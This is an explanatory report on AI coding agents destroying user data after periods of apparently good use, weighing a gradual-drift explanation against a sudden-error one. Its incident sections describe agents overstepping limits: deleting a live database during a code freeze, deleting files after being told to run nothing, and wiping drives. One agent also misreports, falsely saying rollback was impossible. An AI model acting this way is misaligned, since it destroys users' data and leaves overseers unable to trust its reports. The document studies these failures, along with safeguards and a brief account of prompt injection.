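# AI agent failures after trouble-free use: gradual drift or sudden error

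## What happened, and what is in dispute

In July 2025 an AI agent built by the software company Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was on his ninth day of building software with the agent and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change a system. Fortune reported that the deletion removed records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin later recovered the data with Replit's rollback function, which the agent had wrongly reported would not work in this case.

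An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands, editing files or calling online services. Since the SaaStr deletion, other users have reported that an agent wiped an inbox, a disk or a company's bookings, in several cases after it had worked well for some time. People disagree about what led to these failures. One explanation is that the people involved had gradually loosened their safeguards (the technical barriers that limit what an agent can do or undo) and their oversight (their own checking of its actions). The other is that an error occurred without any such change, perhaps where there had never been a safeguard.

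### From instruction to action

A language model by itself only produces text. Another program turns that text into actions, such as opening files and running commands, and applies the permission settings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, calls this program the harness.

Suppose a user types "clear out the old test files". The harness sends the model that sentence and the record of the session so far. The model replies with a proposed command, such as one that deletes a folder. The harness checks the command against the permission settings, then runs it, blocks it or shows the user an approval prompt, which is a request for permission to run it. If the command runs, the harness adds its output to the record and sends the longer record to the model, which proposes another command. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, this cycle repeats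 until the task is done.

One instruction can therefore set off many actions. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an OpenAI post about its coding agent Codex, Bolin (2026) notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. A person who wants to stop one of these calls has to do so after the agent proposes it and before it runs. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists verifying results as a phase of the loop, but the model does this check itself, after the action, when it may be too late. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its database in nine seconds in April 2026, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026).

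### The controls a user can relax

Approval prompts are the most visible control. In Claude Code, the prompt shows the command with a short description, such as "Run the test suite", and offers three choices: yes, no, and yes with "don't ask again". According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command writes a rule to a settings file, and the rule applies to later sessions in the same project. A user can therefore give up a check permanently with one keystroke at any time, including the first day of use.

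Under an auto-approve setting, the agent acts without approval prompts. Cursor, another coding agent, called this YOLO mode and Google's Antigravity called it Turbo, according to *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data* by the security vendor Adversa AI. Claude Code has a bypass mode, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated environments where the agent cannot cause damage. But 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

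That announcement also made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans from 14 August 2026. In this mode, an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions in the user's place and blocks those it rates as destructive or irreversible. Manual approval prompts return after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This change complicates later inquiries into failures, because a lack of approval prompts is no longer a sign that the user switched them off.

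A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. In Codex, the operating system enforces these limits. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, by default commands can write only inside the current project folder and temporary directories, and they cannot use the network. The agent can delete files in the project folder, but the version history kept there is read-only.

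OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the sandbox and the approval policy as separate controls. The sandbox limits what a command can do, and the approval policy determines when the program must stop and ask before going beyond those limits. If a user turns off every prompt but keeps the sandbox, a stray command to delete the home folder would still fail. Full-access mode removes both controls, so the agent can run commands on the whole computer without asking permission. After OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model deleted several users' files in July 2026, the company's Thibault Sottiaux wrote that this happened most often in full-access mode (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

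A sandbox on a laptop does little to protect remote services. What an agent can do there depends on its credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens it uses to log in. A service will usually carry out a request that comes with a valid token, whether a person or an agent sent it. Restricting credentials limits the damage a mistake can do, and OpenAI's cloud version of Codex goes further by removing stored secrets before the agent starts work. The tokens at PocketOS had broad permissions, and Jacobs describes in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* how they let the agent reach from one environment into another.

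Software teams normally also keep a test copy of their data separate from the production database, the live one that customers and staff depend on. A command that empties the test copy does little harm. In Lemkin's case, Replit's platform did not reliably separate the two. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and Fortune reported that the company then introduced automatic separation.

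Backups don't stop an agent from deleting data, but they can make the deletion reversible if the agent cannot delete them too. PocketOS kept its newer backups on the same storage volume as the live data, and a single call erased both.

How a control can fail depends partly on how much work it takes to set up. Prompts and sandboxes are settings that a user can turn off in the middle of a task because they get in the way. Restricted credentials, a separate test database and an independent backup take work to build, and a small team may never have built them.

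### Why an instruction is not a barrier

Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The model receives an instruction like this as text, along with the code, error messages and output of earlier commands. The instruction affects which replies are likely, but the harness does not normally check commands against it before running them. Anthropic states explicitly that Claude Code's permission rules are enforced by the program, while instructions affect only what the model attempts.

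A deny rule works differently because it is part of the harness. Claude Code checks deny rules before all others, and according to Anthropic's page on permission modes, they block even in bypass mode. But a deny rule for a shell command matches the command's text, so the same program called in another form can run despite the rule. For this reason, Anthropic refers users to the sandbox, whose protection does not depend on how a command is worded.

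Instructions can also disappear during a long session, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the session uses up that space, the harness performs context compaction, which clears old command outputs and replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. This may drop a detailed instruction from the first hour, leaving the agent to work without a rule that the user believes is in force. Length of use can therefore matter for a reason unrelated to anyone's habits.

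An agent can also violate an instruction that is still present. In December 2025, a developer using Cursor's Plan Mode, which is supposed to prevent execution, wrote "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". Adversa AI reports that the agent acknowledged the order and then deleted about 70 files. A member of Cursor's staff confirmed a bug in the mode's enforcement, so the mode's restriction failed as well as the developer's instruction.

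A code freeze given only as a message to the agent is a request of the same sort. A conventional software team can enforce a freeze by revoking permission to publish changes. Lemkin could not find an equivalent in Replit, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his conclusion that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in such products.

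### Three explanations

According to the drift account, the failure did harm because trouble-free use had led people to relax safeguards and oversight, or to accept warnings. The typical case would be someone who reads every command in the first week and is approving them without reading them by the sixth.

According to the sudden-error account, the failure was a mistake about as likely on the first day as on the last. On this view, the clean record before it was luck, and the failure could have happened without any change in people's habits.

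According to the missing-safeguard account, the safeguard that would have prevented the harm was absent from the start, so no gradual drift was needed. A database without an independent backup is as exposed on the first day of use as it is months later.

These accounts can be combined, because they partly answer different questions. An error may occur at random, the lack of a backup may turn it into a lasting loss, and weeks of good results may explain why nobody had made one. Adversa AI's post includes elements of each. It describes trust building up while the tools work, and people turning the prompts off. Yet Adversa estimates that switched-off guardrails explain only about half of its nine cases, and it traces the largest group to ordinary slips, such as a file path without quotation marks. In Adversa's view, the cases all lacked a layer of control between the agent and the data. Adversa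 sells such a layer, so this claim calls for some caution. How much each explanation contributes to a given case remains in dispute.

### The incidents and the use that preceded them

The drift account requires a period of good experience before the failure, and many commentators assume there was one. The description "long trouble-free use" often comes from the press or a commentator, with little evidence from the user. Adversa AI describes tools that work for weeks without major failures but does not link this to a particular case. It gives the length of prior use for only one of the nine users on its list, a programme manager who had worked with Cursor since March 2025 and lost his files that June.

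Other records were shorter, or came from different conditions. Vanlightly recounts that Anurag Gupta was only trying out Google's Gemini CLI agent when it destroyed his files. TechRadar's *I broke something* reports that Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, tested the agent OpenClaw on a small "toy" inbox before giving it her real one, so the good results came from an easier task. The same article is mainly about a developer for whom ten repair jobs in a single batch went smoothly before the eleventh deleted 48,218 files.

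Slashdot noted that the GPT-5.6 deletions came to light in the month the model was released. Any longer record those users had was therefore with older models. One of the deletions happened an hour and 21 minutes into a session, according to the vendor blog Hyrax (2026).

Lemkin's nine days were not trouble-free, so his case does not fit the picture of a reliable tool that failed without notice. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* lists unauthorised changes, overwritten code and made-up data among his complaints from before the deletion. In his own post about the loss, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, he describes the agent as "constantly ignoring code freezes". The drift account covers the acceptance of warnings, so it may well fit a user who carries on after warnings like these.

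The table lists the main cases, including Antigravity's deletion of a whole drive and the developer Alexey Grigorev's data loss. Tom's Hardware's *Google's Agentic AI wipes user's entire hard drive without permission* covered the first, and HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* appears to mention the second without naming Grigorev. Adversa AI dates the Gemini CLI loss to November 2025, but Vanlightly came across it a few days after the Replit deletion, which suggests it happened in July.

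| Date | Agent and user | Prior use as reported | Loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Cursor, a programme manager | About three months | Everything on his computer; partial recovery from cloud copies | Adversa AI |
| July 2025 | Replit's agent, Jason Lemkin | Nine days, with repeated trouble | Production database; recovered by rollback | The Register |
| July 2025 | Gemini CLI, Anurag Gupta | Trying the tool out | A folder of files | Vanlightly |
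| November 2025 | Google Antigravity, a photographer | No length given | The whole D: drive | Tom's Hardware |
| February 2026 | OpenClaw, Summer Yue | Successful test on a "toy" inbox | Hundreds of emails deleted or archived | TechRadar |
| Early 2026 | Claude, Alexey Grigorev | No length given | A production setup with 2.5 years of records | HotHardware |
| April 2026 | Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, PocketOS | No length given | Production database and newer backups; the founder at first reported three months of bookings gone | Jacobs |
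| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Matt Shumer and Bruno Lemos | Model released that month | Almost all of Shumer's files; a production database of Lemos's | Slashdot |
| September 2026 (press reports) | Claude Code, a developer | Ten of eleven jobs in the batch went smoothly | 48,218 files and the local version history | TechRadar |

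## The case that safeguards loosened gradually

Researchers developed the drift account before AI agents existed, while studying accidents in spaceflight, aviation, shipping and the armed forces. They repeatedly found that the people involved had been following normal practice, which had changed over the years. When people relax a precaution and nothing bad follows, they tend to conclude that they never needed it.

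### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart just after launch in January 1986, and its crew of seven died. The rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed, letting hot gas escape. Engineers had seen gas damage O-rings on earlier flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) asked why NASA had kept flying despite this damage. Her explanation was what she called the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat repeated departures from its own standard as acceptable.

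The process ran in a cycle. After a flight, engineers found O-ring erosion that the design did not allow for. They analysed the damage and looked for a remedy, such as the heat-resistant putty that Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes as an additional sealant. They then judged that the shuttle could fly with whatever erosion remained, partly because the joint had a second O-ring, which had held back the gas each time. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA waived its O-ring requirements, in effect accepting flights with minimal erosion. The shuttle flew again and came back. When engineers next found erosion, they compared it with the amount they had already accepted instead of the original requirement, so somewhat worse damage looked like a small change.

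The evidence was hard to interpret at the time. In a later chapter, *System Effects*, Vaughan explains that a flight with little or no damage often followed a bad one, which convinced the engineers they had fixed the problem. Some incidents were so unusual that nobody expected them to happen again. Others happened so often that the engineers took them as a sign the machine was working as predicted.

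NASA had a safeguard against poor judgement, a formal four-level review before each launch that was meant to challenge the engineers' risk assessments. But the reviewers depended on the project groups for their information, so they kept approving what the groups had already accepted. This happened without anyone needing to hide anything, and Vaughan writes that everyone at the agency knew about the erosion and its history. Schedules also mattered. NASA halted flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for a thorough study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

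The shuttle programme had flown 24 missions without losing a vehicle before the Challenger accident in 1986. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that NASA had accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time".

According to Psych Safety's summary of her book, Vaughan found that NASA broke no rules in deciding to launch Challenger and that the decision came from conformity to the agency's norms. People often retell it instead as a story about ignoring rules. An investigator looking for broken rules would have found little, but comparing the 1986 standard with the original one would have shown how far it had moved.

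In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of foam struck it during launch. Foam had been coming loose for years, and the programme's manager said, "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan was on the staff of the investigating board, which compared the accident's organisational causes with Challenger's and found few differences. The repetition is good evidence that Challenger resulted from more than a single bad decision. But both cases come from one agency, and Vaughan worked on both analyses, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

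### Why ordinary work moves towards accidents

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives a general reason why working practice tends to become less careful over time rather than more. Workers look for ways to do a job with less effort, and managers press for lower costs. People vary how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules, and these two pressures steadily push them towards quicker and cheaper methods. Working practice therefore moves towards the boundary of safe operation. Safety campaigns can counter this, but only while they continue.

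Rasmussen also explained why people don't notice safeguards loosening. A dangerous plant usually has several defences, so weakening one has no visible effect while the others hold. The accident happens when the last defence is gone and "a quite normal variation in somebody's behaviour" sets it off. Rasmussen argued that without that variation, another would probably have caused the accident later.

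Suppose a developer turns off approval prompts while the company still has an independent backup. Months later, a colleague cancels the backup to save money, assuming somebody checks what the agent does. Neither change has any visible effect until the agent deletes the database. The deletion may be an entirely random mistake. This is the most persuasive form of the drift account because it is consistent with the sudden-error account of the mistake itself, and drift is needed only to explain why the mistake did lasting harm.

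In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a retired US Army colonel, examines how groups rely on one another through a 1994 accident in which two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The original orders for the no-fly zone had clear rules for coordinating aircraft. *Practical drift and logistics policy* (Paparone and Topic, 2015) describes how units made dozens of practical local adjustments as they rotated in and out, and how the orders slowly lost their original purpose, a process Snook called practical drift.

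*Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014) describes Snook's model as a sequence. Planners write rules for the worst case. Staff follow them at first, but on most days parts of the rules seem pointless. Each group then adapts the rules to its own work, and every day without an incident reinforces the adapted version. Eventually a rare situation makes the groups depend on one another, and each assumes the others still follow the written rules. The colleague makes this assumption in the example of the developer and the backup.

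Bisbey also warns against adding stricter rules after an accident, which is the usual response. Stricter rules widen the gap between the rules and daily work, so people start adapting again. By the same reasoning, a company that adds many more approval prompts after a deletion may give its users more reason to turn them off.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker generalised the theory in his book *Drift into Failure* (2011). According to its publisher, Dekker argues that failure grows out of the same relationships that make an organisation successful. His evidence is easiest to check in an earlier paper, *Why we need new accident models*, which traces the maintenance history behind the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 in 2000. The aircraft became uncontrollable when a screw mechanism in its tail failed. Mechanics were supposed to grease the screw at regular intervals and measure the wear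 on its thread.

| Date | Flight hours between greasings | Flight hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s (manufacturer's advice) | 300 to 350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | about 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | about 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | about 6,400 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 9,550 |

The greasing interval grew about eightfold in small steps, and the regulator accepted the changes. The airline could immediately measure the time and money it saved, but it had no comparable measure of the safety it was losing, and the aircraft kept landing safely after each extension. Dekker argues that each success became the starting point for the next extension, although those successes may have been partly luck. Nobody required the mechanics to record the wear they measured, so the airline had no series of figures that could have shown the trend.

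The last greasing before the crash may not have happened. Investigators found no sign of it on the recovered screw, which may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. A single lapse may therefore also have contributed to the accident. Under the manufacturer's original advice, one missed greasing would have left a gap of 600 to 700 hours, so the longer schedule made the same lapse more dangerous by leaving a gap several times as long.

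Success can also be a good reason to relax a precaution. Until 1985 the airline checked for wear every 2,500 hours, more often than the manufacturer recommended, so it had some room to check less often. Its mistake was to judge each new interval against the previous one. A developer who stops reading harmless test commands after a month may likewise have learned correctly that they don't need review. This becomes drift when the developer also lets commands that can delete data run without review, without asking what the original check was for.

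Bisbey notes that what people knew about practical drift came from looking back after accidents, so hindsight may have biased all this research. We also learn little from this method about how often people relax a precaution without having an accident.

### Rehberger's transfer to AI agents

Before AI agents were common, Schneier (2016), in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, applied the idea to security work, especially incident response, where people cannot be taken out of the process. He offered general advice, such as watching for weak signals, and said that monitoring never ends.

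In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in an essay called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He says companies treat a language model's output as reliable, even though it is probabilistic and the model therefore will not follow instructions consistently. This usually goes well, and over time, he argues, vendors and organisations lower their guard or skip human oversight because "it worked last time", a phrase very close to the commission's verdict on Challenger.

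The software developer Simon Willison endorsed the essay on 10 December. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) wrote that it addressed prompt injection, which he had worried about for some time. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the agent will read, and the agent may then carry them out. Willison asked whether anyone would care about this weakness before it caused serious economic harm.

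In the passage Willison quotes, Rehberger claims that models fail to follow instructions, which applies to an agent that deletes a database by mistake. But he adds that the problem is worst when an attacker is involved, and he concludes that organisations mistake the absence of a successful attack for strong security. The deletions in the table of incidents above were accidents, so only part of his argument applies to them directly.

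The difference matters because a clean record is better evidence about accidents than about attacks. If nobody has yet tried to attack an agent, a year without a successful attack shows almost nothing about how it would cope with one. But every task an agent completes is a small test for accidents, so a thousand harmless commands suggest that it rarely makes mistakes on commands of that kind. They are weak evidence about unusual situations, such as an expired password or a nearly full disk, in which the agent might try something new. Relying on a clean record is therefore more reasonable than Rehberger's conclusion about attacks suggests, though still risky.

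Rehberger writes about vendors and organisations, but Willison has since described a similar change in himself. According to a summary by Personal Learnings, he wrote in May 2026 that he no longer reviewed every line his agents produced, even for production code, because the agents had become reliable. He warned about the normalization of deviance in the same post. This is one person's report, and the summary mentions no resulting accident. His account still shows a careful user relaxing his oversight because of good results, despite knowing the theory that warns against doing so.

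### Relaxed controls and accepted warnings

The drift account contains two claims that people often confuse. The first is that people relax their controls because nothing has gone wrong. The second is that small things do go wrong, and people see these warnings but come to accept them.

Flight 261 is mainly a case of relaxed controls. The airline lengthened its maintenance intervals while the aircraft kept flying without apparent trouble. Most of that lengthening came before a late warning in 1997, when a wear check found the screw exactly at the allowable limit. After a more favourable second check, the airline returned the aircraft to service without replacing any parts.

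Challenger is mainly a case of tolerating warning signs. NASA kept its launch review in place throughout, and engineers continued to inspect and discuss the O-rings, but they came to consider more damage normal. Earlier flights had shown visible problems without destroying a shuttle, so this was not neglect brought on by a trouble-free record.

Gradual loosening also seems to fit one of the agent cases better than the other. Summer Yue gave OpenClaw access to her real inbox after it had done well on a small test inbox, which looks like relaxing a safeguard after success. Jason Lemkin had already complained repeatedly about Replit's agent and was still watching it. If drift explains his case at all, it is because he kept working with the agent on a live system after seeing it ignore his instructions.

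Each claim calls for a different remedy. A user who relaxes controls after a quiet period needs a barrier that works even when the user is less careful, such as credentials that cannot delete anything. Such a barrier would also help a user who sees warning signs and carries on, but that user already has information to act on, so a rule agreed in advance would be enough. The rule could be to stop using the agent on live data the first time it breaks an explicit instruction.

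### What the drift account predicts

If relaxed controls explain a failure, a control should have been in force on one date and gone by a later one. For Flight 261, the maintenance schedules provide these dates. For a coding agent, they could be when a user chose "don't ask again", which the settings file records, or when someone gave the agent a more powerful token. A user who turned on full-access mode in the first hour may have been careless, but a period of good results could not have led to that decision.

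Past success should also be the reason the user loosened the safeguards. This is harder to show, because Rasmussen's pressure towards less effort is present from the first day, and people also turn off prompts because they find them annoying. The best evidence would be something the user wrote at the time, such as a message saying that the agent had been fine for weeks and no longer needed checking. An explanation given after the loss is weaker evidence, because by then the user is looking for a story that explains it.

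For the drift account to hold, the control that the user gave up must also have been able to stop the specific command that did the damage. Suppose a user read every command at first but later stopped, and the agent then deleted a folder through a script with a harmless name. The user might have approved that script even in the first week, in which case the weaker oversight did not cause the loss.

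If the claim about accepted warnings is right, there should instead be earlier incidents that the user noticed, judged tolerable and then used as the standard for later ones. An agent that edits a file it was told to leave alone might alarm the user the first time and barely bother them the fifth. Earlier errors alone are not enough evidence, because almost every long session with an agent contains some. The user must also have become more tolerant of them. If the user objected as strongly to the last violation as to the first, the warnings never became normal, and the decision to continue needs another explanation, such as a deadline or the money already spent.

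Changing the standard does not always reduce safety. Anthropic's switch to auto mode relaxed human oversight on a clear date, but it made users less safe only if the classifier catches fewer harmful actions than the users did. A user who had stopped reading the prompts was probably catching very few.

### One user and a few days

Vaughan's work may not apply to these cases. She studied a large agency over several years, and she describes the normalization of deviance as an organisational phenomenon, according to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*. Most of the agent cases involve one person or a very small company, and Lemkin had been using Replit's agent for only nine days.

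Much of her explanation does not apply to a developer working alone. At NASA, budgets and launch schedules set from above kept the work moving, and the organisation's structure kept reviewers from seeing how serious the problem was. A lone developer has no reviewers and no chain of command where information can get lost. The case also lacks the groups Snook describes, each relying on rules the others have abandoned, unless one counts the companies that supply the agent and the database.

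The feedback loop at the centre of the theory requires only that a person repeatedly gets away with something and that the person's standard can shift in response. *Normalization of deviance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same process in everyday life, for example when a teacher sets a deadline and then accepts everyone's late work. Rasmussen's model also includes individuals who adapt their own work to save effort. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned his description into a computer simulation, in which the pressures he named were enough to produce the drift he described. This shows that the theory is consistent, but it is not evidence that people using AI agents behave this way.

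In one respect, a single user may be more vulnerable to drift than NASA was. NASA had written requirements and needed a formal waiver to depart from them. Someone using an agent at home usually has no written standard, only a sense of what seems safe, which can change without their deciding to change it. This makes drift easier and also harder to prove afterwards.

The loop depends more on the number of repetitions than on how much time passes. The shuttle programme completed 24 successful flights before Challenger was lost, and a coding agent can take hundreds of actions in response to one instruction. But an action counts as a repetition only if the user had a real chance to check the agent and chose to check less. NASA's engineers examined the shuttle after each flight and made a decision about the next, whereas a user who lets an agent run fifty commands unseen has made one decision and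 has learned only that the result looked right.

By that measure, nine days of intensive work could be long enough for safeguards to loosen. One of the GPT-5.6 deletions happened in a session of an hour and 21 minutes, which seems too short, though the user may have brought habits formed with an older model.

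## The case that these were sudden errors

On the sudden-error account, the agent makes damaging mistakes at some low rate, and sooner or later a user encounters one. *ИИ-модель от OpenAI удаляет файлы и загружает вирусы* (Российская газета, 2026), a Russian newspaper article, gives the usual reason for expecting such mistakes. Unlike a calculator, which returns the same answer every time, a language model produces its replies with certain probabilities, so an unwanted reply is always possible. When the model controls a computer, that reply may be a command that deletes files.

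This doesn't establish how large the risk is, or that it stays constant from day to day. But a constant risk is enough to produce weeks of good work followed by a disaster, a pattern that many people take as a sign of drift.

### Clean runs under a constant risk

Let p be the chance that a single command does serious damage. Assume for now that p is the same for every command and that the result of one command has no effect on the next. The chance that one command does no serious damage is then 1 − p. For two commands in a row, it is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and for n in a row, it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

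If an agent runs 200 commands a day and each command has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, about 84% of users would get through 1,800 commands without one (0.9999^1,800 ≈ 0.84). That is nine days of use, the length of Lemkin's time with Replit's agent. About 30% would get through sixty days, or 12,000 commands.

| Chance of disaster per command | Users with a clean record after 9 days | Users with a clean record after 60 days |
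|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | Almost none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 84% | 30% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 89% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.98% | 99.9% |

At a disaster rate of 1 in 10,000, about 87% of users would have at least a week of trouble-free use before their first disaster, and about half would have at least five weeks. Most users could honestly report that the agent had worked well until the day it failed, even though neither the agent nor their habits had changed.

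Under the formula, the daily risk also doesn't depend on how many clean days came before. A user who has had 59 clean days has about a 2% chance of disaster on the sixtieth, the same as on the first.

### What a clean record can rule out

A clean record does contain some information, because it makes very high failure rates implausible. To find out how much it rules out, look for the value of p at which a run of n clean commands would have only a 5% chance of happening:

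(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Any higher value of p would make the clean record less than 5% likely. Statisticians therefore treat 3/n as an upper limit on p at 95% confidence, and call this the rule of three.

For 1,800 clean commands, the limit on the failure rate is 3/1,800, or 1 in 600. At 200 commands a day, an agent with that rate would cause a disaster every three days on average. Nine clean days therefore do not rule out a rate that hardly anyone would tolerate. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a user would need 30,000 clean commands, which would take 150 days.

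Even this limit is generous, because most commands cannot destroy anything. The relevant trials are only the actions that could do harm if they went wrong. If one command in a hundred deletes or overwrites something, 1,800 commands contain only 18 such trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate for those is about 1 in 6.

A company with many users can see failures often even when each user almost never does. Suppose 100,000 people each run 200 commands a day, and the chance p that a command causes a disaster is only 1 in 10 million. Together they run 20 million commands a day, so on average there are two disasters a day, but each person would wait about 137 years for one. A company can therefore truthfully call a failure extremely rare while several users post about lost files in the same week. OpenAI called the GPT-5.6 deletions extremely rare and put them at a handful of cases, according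 to The Decoder.

The news coverage does not establish how rare such failures are. Adversa AI found nine documented cases in fourteen months, but nobody knows how many commands agents ran in that time or how many people lost files without posting about it. The coverage also leaves out users whose sixty days were uneventful.

The probability p is certainly not exactly constant. Some tasks are riskier than others, and an agent may lose an instruction to context compaction late in a session. The model can also change without the user doing anything. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* covers a case in which an automatic safety measure had downgraded the session to an older model, Opus 4.8, before the fatal error, and the switch may have contributed. All of this is consistent with the sudden-error account, which requires only that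 the risk did not rise because people had come to trust the agent.

### The files that Gemini CLI lost

Gupta, a product manager, lost a folder of files to Google's command-line agent on 21 July 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI*. Dev.ua reports that Lemkin's loss a few days earlier had made Gupta curious, and he set up a test environment to see how well Gemini CLI handled commands on Windows.

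He asked the agent to reorganise a folder. Its command to create a new folder failed, but the agent carried on as though the folder existed and tried to move the files there one by one. In an analysis reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Gupta worked out that the Windows move command renames a file when the destination does not exist. The first file therefore took the name of the missing folder. Each later file took the same name and overwrote the one before it until, as Slashdot notes, only the last file survived.

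Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to reverse what it had done. That failed too, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*. The agent then wrote the message that made the case famous: "I have failed you completely and catastrophically." In the same message, it attributed the loss to a folder command that had "likely failed silently". Readers discussed the message under *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, which Gupta posted as anuraag2601.

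A model's explanation after the event is a guess about what happened. Adversa instead attributes the error to a bug in the harness, which misread the failed command's error code as success. If so, chance played a smaller part in the loss than it does in the usual sudden-error account, because the harness would misread the same failure every time, and only whether a folder command failed would vary. The agent could still have discovered the problem by listing the folder's contents once, and Adversa points out that it never did.

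Gupta had a good record with the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which he used for everyday tasks, according to *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025), a repost of Mashable's report. He had only tested the agent itself, and he told Mashable that it was "quite bad, slow". He said this after the loss, so it isn't clear whether he had seen these faults as warnings beforehand. He had already heard of Lemkin's loss, but that was a warning about another company's product.

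Gupta's agent seems to have had fairly tight permissions. Its message referred to security constraints that kept it from searching outside the project folder. These did not protect the files inside that folder, which the agent needed to be able to move. The accounts do not mention any loosening of the constraints before the failure, and Adversa's entry for the guardrails in force does not cover approval prompts. Prompts might have made little difference anyway, because someone reading each command would have seen a request to create a folder and then requests to move files into it, which was what Gupta had asked for.

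Gradual drift therefore explains very little in this case. Gupta had not had weeks of trouble-free use before the error, which came during a trial he had set up out of curiosity. The case is good evidence that an agent can fail at the start of use, but it is not evidence about failures after long use.

### The eleventh job

The loss of 48,218 files in September 2026 came after ten repair jobs in the same batch had gone smoothly. A developer was using Claude Code to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar, the instructions were to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone.

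The last job was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. The existing mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location. These pointed to the developer's live working files, so a program that deleted a junction's contents would delete the originals.

The project's script for building the mirror could not refresh it in place. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the agent responded by writing its own cleanup script. The cleanup script's guard for linked folders protected the junctions themselves but missed the folders nested below them. In 103 seconds the script removed 55,550 files, only 7,332 of which it was supposed to remove.

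It also destroyed most of the project's Git repository, the store of earlier versions on the same computer. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of filenames, but the files' contents were gone. The developer had no remote copy. The agent reported the damage immediately, in a message telling the developer to stop and read.

Neither TechRadar article gives the developer's approval settings or how long they had used Claude Code, so the ten jobs are the only prior use on record. The agent could apparently reach the live files throughout. The articles mention no change in its permissions between the tenth and eleventh jobs, and no earlier deletions or ignored instructions. The closest thing to a warning came during the last job, when the normal script did not work and the agent improvised a replacement.

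Ten successes are very weak evidence that an eleventh job will be safe. The rule of three is slightly rough with so few trials, but an exact calculation puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 26%, so the developer could rule out only rates above about one job in four, at 95% confidence. Even that figure assumes that the jobs were alike, and the eleventh involved clearing out a folder full of junctions, which the others may not have done.

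The best argument for a sudden error is that the same script would have deleted the same files if the mirror had been the first job. Anyone who attributes the loss to drift would need to show that the developer watched the eleventh job less closely than the first. Even close watching might not have prevented the loss. The script deleted about 540 files a second, so the developer would have had to stop it before it ran, and a reviewer who saw its guard for linked folders could easily have approved it.

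A sudden error explains the deletion, but the loss was permanent because there was no backup. In an archived copy of the Reddit post, the developer admitted, "I was not properly using GitHub", the service where many programmers keep remote copies of their work.

### How often agents destroy data in tests

Incidents like these don't show how often agents fail, because nobody counts the similar sessions that ended well. AI developers do measure destructive actions before releasing a model, and publish the results in a document called a system card.

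OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test for accidental data loss. Testers place a user's changes and data in the workspace in ways meant to cause mistakes, then give the model a task to complete without overwriting them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the family, scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below the 0.88 of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The smaller models Terra and Luna scored 0.81 and 0.73. Because a model can avoid all damage by doing nothing, OpenAI also scores whether it completes the task correctly without overwriting anything. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44 on this.

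OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke the mistake, so the scores do not mean that Sol destroys data in one ordinary task out of six. OpenAI had previously tested and deployed its models with extra prompts urging caution, but for GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead. Part of the small decline from GPT-5.5 may come from this change.

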